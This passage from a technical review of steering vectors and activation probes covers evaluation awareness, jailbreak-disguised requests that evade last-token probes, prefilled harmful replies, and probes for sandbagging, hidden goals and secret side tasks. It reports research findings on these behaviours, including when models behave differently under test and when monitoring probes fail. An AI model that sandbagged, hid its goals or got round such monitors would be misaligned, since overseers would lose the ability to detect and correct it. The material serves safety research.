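In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability of "Step" as the first word, and its benefit was smaller. When the model always chose the most probable token, putting "Step" at the end of the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later words, where it was not needed.

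Vectors added at earlier layers pass through more of the model, so their effect varies from token to token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift in a token's state one layer after the vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The similarity fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3. The vector at the second-to-last layer also promoted "To" at the start, but later in the solution it promoted words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin a line of code. The first-token result therefore applies to last-layer vectors, and vectors at earlier layers can affect tokens throughout a reply.

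How long an effect lasts also depends on what researchers measure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times for every token. Steering changed later states and the output for about 32 tokens. That figure covers changes of any kind, and it is only a rough guide to persistence because it comes from a check that the steering code worked. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make correct answers more likely, but none did so consistently.

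Adding a steering vector repeatedly can keep its effect from fading. In an earlier test, Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and counted how many paragraphs began with a word of doubt such as "Wait". Without steering, the share was 16% in the first five paragraphs and 47% in paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, it did not exceed 0.5% in any part of the answer. Delaying the first intervention made little difference. Solutions were 49% shorter when steering began at the first break and 44% shorter when it began after 1,024 tokens.

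However, a steady effect is more useful in some places than others, because some checks catch real mistakes. On competition problems, Vitenko's vector lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size. A probe at paragraph breaks predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check was about to start, but two attempts to steer more selectively did not improve the tradeoff between accuracy and length.

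### Effects opposite to those intended

Steering is unreliable even at a single position. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. For each question, they measured how much the vector raised the score of the answer that matched the target behaviour relative to the other answer. The average effect was positive, but the vector had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

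The average effect can easily be positive even with this many reversals. If the effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a third of them are negative when μ is 0.43σ, and 3% are negative when μ is about 1.9σ.

The vectors worked better on datasets where the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups were well separated along the vector. Braun and colleagues also varied the training prompts, taking some vectors at the answer and others at the last prompt token. These vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none clearly worked better than the rest, so a poor choice of extraction position is unlikely to explain most of the reversals.

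Braun and colleagues scored only the answer token, so position in the reply can't explain the differences they found between questions. This also means the study does not show whether a vector that works on the first word of a reply will still work on the hundredth.

Gao and colleagues also found large differences in how prompts respond to steering. For each prompt, they computed the direction that would turn its ordinary state into one that expressed the target concept. In Gemma, prompts with similar directions did not tend to start showing the concept at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). They argue that different mixtures of overlapping concepts can produce the same direction, so the direction alone cannot predict the outcome.

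How well steering works also depends on the target language. Srivastav counted a generation as successful if it was in the intended language and not too repetitive. Over the same range of layers and steering strengths in Qwen 3.5-9B, steering from Chinese to English succeeded in 82.5% of generations, while steering from English to Chinese succeeded in 6.6%.

Little of this unreliability has a demonstrated connection to token position. To separate the possible sources, one can write the effect of a vector on prompt i at position t of the reply as

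effect(i, t) = μ + sᵢ + pₜ + e(i, t)

where μ is the average effect, sᵢ is the part due to the prompt, pₜ is the part due to the position, and e(i, t) is whatever depends on the combination. Braun and colleagues measured many prompts at one position, so they could not estimate pₜ. Sinii and colleagues showed that the position matters a great deal for one kind of vector, but they averaged over prompts and measured token probabilities rather than a target behaviour. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found after a long conversation belongs in the last term, because it depended on what the conversation was about. Estimating all the terms would require adding a vector at one position at a time in many fixed replies, and measuring the intended behaviour at each.

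## Safety claims that rest on prompt-position measurements

Many probes built for AI safety read only the prompt, which can weaken claims that also concern the model's reply. When a probe flags a request for help with a cyberattack, the claim is about the prompt, whose tokens can contain all the evidence. But a claim that a model recognises a test or hides a goal also concerns the reply, because safety depends on what the model does as a result.

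### Does the model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a conversation is a test. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes tests could behave well only on them. Asking the model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure this, since the question itself suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for it in the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B.

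They asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, gave the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and supplied each answer in turn. The direction is the difference between the mean activations at the two kinds of answer letter. To score a new prompt, they averaged the dot product of this direction with the state at each token. Neither step used tokens that the model generated.

Nguyen and colleagues chose a probe direction from layer 23 that separated test questions from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length. The 0.816 figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the layer on the same dataset. On four datasets built to test for deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the examples as test-like. They conclude that such tests may already look artificial to models.

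They also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. When they told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, or about two percentage points, while adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The direction therefore had little influence on the answers. But a model can follow an instruction to do badly without recognising a test, so this result is weak evidence about what the probe measures.

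### Layout and wording

Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, so a probe meant to detect tests can do well by recognising their layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose by having a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. The probes read the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of prompts they classified as tests.

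| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's output (first row) depended almost entirely on the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had no similar effect, so the probe responded to the structure of a benchmark question rather than its style.

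The probe in the second row may not solve the problem, because its score of 100% suggests that it learned to recognise a dataset. The casual test prompts were opening lines from a dataset of everyday dialogues, and such lines give little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so the result can't rule out that the probe recognises the dataset.

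A probe that follows layout may still be accurate about the model, because the model may use layout too. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and the models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. The models gave these reasons when asked, and they may use different cues when they are not asked.

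The wording of the training prompts also affects the probe direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 directions, all from the same tasks. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

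Changing the wording could reverse a conclusion about model size. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe performance was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, although both pairs presented the test in the same way. Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A result from a single pair of wordings therefore can't show that one model is more aware of tests than another.

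### From the prompt to what the model writes

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a probe's scores with what models wrote. The probe was a direction computed at the last prompt token from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the direction separated benchmark prompts from user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models then wrote three replies to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness.

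The judge rated generated text, not the prompt or the hidden states. Its instructions described the text as the model's internal thinking, but the main results use ratings of the response. Either way, the rating measures whether the text mentions a test or an observer, so a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it gets a 0. For each model, at least 93.9% of replies got a 0.

The rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer. That sounds very weak, but a correlation can't be large when almost all the ratings are equal. If a fraction p of replies get a rating above 0, and one treats the rating as simply zero or not, then

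ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) · (2·AUROC − 1)

In Qwen3-32B, p is 0.053, so a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.39. The reported 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, if its sign is as expected. In Nemotron3-49B, p is 0.0017, so a perfect probe's correlation could not exceed 0.07.

Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative. The best random direction in Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.134, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the best random direction did better than the probe. Heidari and colleagues also applied the probe at the last token of the reply and got similarly weak results, so the distance between the prompt and the reply does not explain the weak correlation.

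Heidari and colleagues then gave the same replies to a second judge, which scored them from 0 to 100. It scored 57 to 67% of the replies from chat-trained Olmo 3 models above 0, while the first judge scored only 3 to 6% above 0. Most of the difference came from replies that reasoned about a role or an instruction, which the second judge counted as awareness. Heidari and colleagues read 80 replies that the first judge scored 0 and the second scored at least 75, and only four mentioned an evaluation. The probe predicted the second judge's scores no better than the first's.

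Donnelly and colleagues trained a § marker into Qwen3.5-27B so that the model does not have to mention a test. Their probes worked best at the header that opens the assistant's turn, just before the reasoning. Even there, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets, and directions from pairs of prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. Reading the reply instead of the prompt did not help, since scores on two of the datasets fell to near chance deeper in the reasoning.

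A high score at one position could also disappear at the next. On a set of reasoning puzzles, one of the prompt-based directions had an AUROC of 0.931 at the header and 0.427 at the start of the reasoning, although the layer may have differed. The first word of each puzzle prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the marker on its own with an AUROC of 0.973, so the high score probably had little to do with recognising a test.

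In both studies, directions that failed as probes still worked as steering vectors. Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards the evaluation side and raised the average rating by about 1.5 points. Donnelly and colleagues' direction predicted the marker no better than chance on real user conversations (0.477), but steering with it raised the share of replies with the marker from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. Adding a vector can work even if the model's ordinary states have almost no component along it, so successful steering is not evidence that a probe's readings are correct.

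In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built a probe from supplied answers and applied it to generated reasoning. They computed the probe's direction from the answers "Testing" and "Deployment" in QwQ-32B, and it had an AUROC of 0.814 on held-out prompts. They then found neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being in a test, and fixed their activations at their ordinary average. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and the frozen probe's score fell on 262 passages of reasoning whose text they kept the same.

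This suggests that the change goes deeper than the wording, but Feng and colleagues point out that a lower score means less awareness only if the probe measures awareness. The AUROC for supplied answers does not establish that the probe does so during reasoning. The drop was also only partly specific to the chosen neurons: before the reasoning began, fixing 30,000 of them lowered the score by 1.98, while fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. To validate the probe on reasoning, researchers would need passages of reasoning independently labelled for whether the model had recognised a test.

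### Screening requests

Prompt probes are much better justified for screening requests. Whether a message is a request for help with a crime does not depend on which reply the model samples. The model computes the prompt's hidden states anyway, so probing them adds very little computation, and the software can act before the model generates any tokens. Any gap in position is then within the prompt, between the tokens the probe uses and the tokens that contain the evidence.

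*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows that probing a single token can miss that evidence. The study follows the design of SafeSwitch, in which a probe at the last prompt token determines whether to switch on a component that makes the model refuse. Doda trained the probes on plainly harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on plain harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak prompts, and safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method flagged.

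| Model | Last token: plain | Last token: disguised | Last token: safe | Whole message: disguised | Whole message: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests, but it would also flag more safe prompts. Giving the probe 16 times as many internal dimensions raised detection of disguised requests by six points in Llama, hardly changed it in Mistral and lowered it by eight points in OLMo.

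Doda then ran the same probe over every token of the prompts it had missed. The probe flagged the original request in all 279 cases where that request could be located. However, it also gave a high score to at least one token in every safe prompt, which weakens this evidence. Flagging every prompt with a high-scoring token would catch all the disguised requests, but it would also flag all the safe prompts.

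The method in the last two columns of the table uses the order of the states across the user's message. Doda reduced each state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved conditions. One learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score of a message with T tokens is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

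where z₁ to z_T are the reduced states. This method caught 90 to 94% of the disguised requests that the last-token probe had missed, with fewer false alarms. However, the safe prompts did not have the same kind of text around them, so the method may partly detect the disguise. Testing harmless requests inside the same text would show how much.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found a similar problem with much longer prompts. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by up to a million tokens of code. The table gives the error rates in percent.

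| Probe | Training prompts | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | Short | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | Short | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10 tokens | Short | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention-weighted average | Short and long | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | Short | 0.0 | 82.1 |

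The two weaknesses described earlier become severe in prompts this long. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short request, and taking the maximum over single tokens raises many false alarms. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights must still sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so the other tokens can still dilute the signal. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens prevents the rest of the prompt from doing this.

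Either a new architecture or new training data was therefore enough to fix most of the long-prompt problem. The researchers preferred the new architecture because training on long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold. But the ten-token probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded.

Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. In the researchers' tests, using a probe and sending the 8% of cases where it was least certain to a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone. These results cover only probes on the input, which can't detect when a harmless-looking request has led to a harmful reply. Kramár and colleagues list probes on the output as future work.

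### Hidden behaviour and visible instructions

Probes for hidden behaviour can detect the wrong thing because of how researchers obtain their examples. The easiest way to make a model sandbag is to tell it to in the system prompt, a block of instructions before the user's message. The instruction then appears in all of the sandbagging examples and none of the honest ones. A probe that averages over all the tokens can read the instruction directly, and one that reads only the answer can pick up traces of it, because the answer's tokens attend to the instruction. Either probe could reach an AUROC of 1 without detecting anything about how the model chose its answer, and would probably fail on a model that sandbags without being told to.

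*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Even the lower scores may be too high if the filter only hides these tokens from the probe, because activations at later tokens can still contain information from them.

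The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study. They showed the behaviour but never put it into words. On these models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on the unfiltered examples, and the bias probe's was 0.58, compared with 0.74. An AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, so the sandbagging probe was useless for its intended purpose. Some of the loss may come from the extra training, which changes the model's hidden states as well as its behaviour.

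Other probes have detected lies that cannot be identified from the text alone. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. The transcripts were otherwise alike and contained no reasoning, yet a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

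The two models have different weights, so the probe might have detected which model it was reading rather than whether that model was lying. But probes could also distinguish a model's true goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. That result could still reflect familiarity, since the model had trained on its true goal. The researchers reduced this risk in many of their tests by asking a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supplying both "Yes." and "No." as replies, and taking the difference between the two scores. This cancels any effect of familiarity that raises both scores equally.

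Several things could explain why these probes succeeded where simpler ones failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, far more varied than most deception datasets. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers at every token of the last two turns. The question about honesty also comes after the statement being judged, so the probe can use what the model represents about its own statement. Other models had written nearly all the training text, which shows that a probe for lies does not have to be trained on the studied model's own lies.

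The researchers also tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task while working on the first. The best probe detected the secret steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The agents had instructions for the secret task in their context, so the probe may have had access to evidence that the language model lacked. But the probe could not have relied on the instructions alone, because the steps an agent took before starting the secret task came after the same instructions and counted as innocent.

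### Inserting a readable position into the reply

A question about honesty, asked after the model has acted, provides a fixed position for applying the probe. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) use the header of the assistant's turn to create such a position while the model is still writing. Suppose the model in the lock-picking example has written as far as position 19. The software makes a temporary branch of the text, adds the header from position 20 onwards and applies a linear probe to the hidden state there. If the probe flags the reply as harmful, the software stops it. Otherwise, the software discards the branch and the model continues from the original text.

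Like the last prompt token, the inserted header is the same every time, but its context includes the reply. The last generated token's context does too, but that token may be a comma in one case and a noun in another, which adds variation unrelated to harm.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on harmful and harmless conversations, taking a state every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each reply. Probes at the inserted header were over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations in models from several families, and probes at the last generated token were consistently less accurate. Of the inserted tokens, the word "assistant" often worked best, and a line break worked much less well.

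In a plot of the hidden states, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the reply and separated as it grew longer. A probe that reads only the prompt would therefore miss useful evidence in these conversations.

The researchers then began the assistant's turn with the start of a harmful reply written by another model. Adding 25 tokens of this text cut ordinary models' refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%. The probe at the inserted header caught nearly all the harmful replies at every length up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the training replies. It almost never raised a false alarm on ordinary benchmark questions.

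Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on these replies, which the studied model read but did not write. They also used prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, where the model writes the harmful reply itself. With the probe in place, the share of successful attempts fell from over 50% to under 3%, so the method also works on text the model generates.

Another version used no probe. The model continued from the inserted header for up to 20 tokens, and the software stopped the reply if it detected a refusal. For most models with good safety training, this stopped over 95% of the replies that began with harmful text. It did worse on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, where the linear probe still worked almost perfectly. A model's hidden states can thus contain a clear signal of harm that does not lead it to refuse.

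Any-Depth Alignment trains and applies its probe at inserted headers, so its success does not show that a probe trained at the original header would work in the middle of a reply. Harmful content is also visible in the text, and an IBM safety model that read the text caught 95.6 to 99.6% of the 500-token examples. A model may recognise a test or hide a goal without leaving such evidence. Donnelly and colleagues got their best results at the header before the reasoning, so inserting another header partway through the reasoning would be a natural next test for evaluation awareness.

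### Which test each claim needs

The right test depends on the claim, and a good result for one claim is weak evidence for the others. The refusal forecasts described earlier don't need to transfer to generated tokens, but showing that a model relies on a direction requires a test that removes it, like those in *DecodeShare*.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The user is asking for something harmful | New prompts of other lengths and formats, including harmless requests in the same format as the harmful ones |
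| The model will probably refuse | Replies to new prompts, with a baseline that uses only the prompt's words |
| The model recognises a test | Tests and ordinary requests with the same layout and several wordings, with labels from the model's behaviour |
| The reply is becoming harmful | The frozen probe on the model's own replies, next to a probe trained at those positions |
| The model is lying or hiding a goal | The same words from models for which they are true and models for which they are false |
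| The model relies on this direction | Removal during the reply, compared with removing other directions that make up as much of the state |
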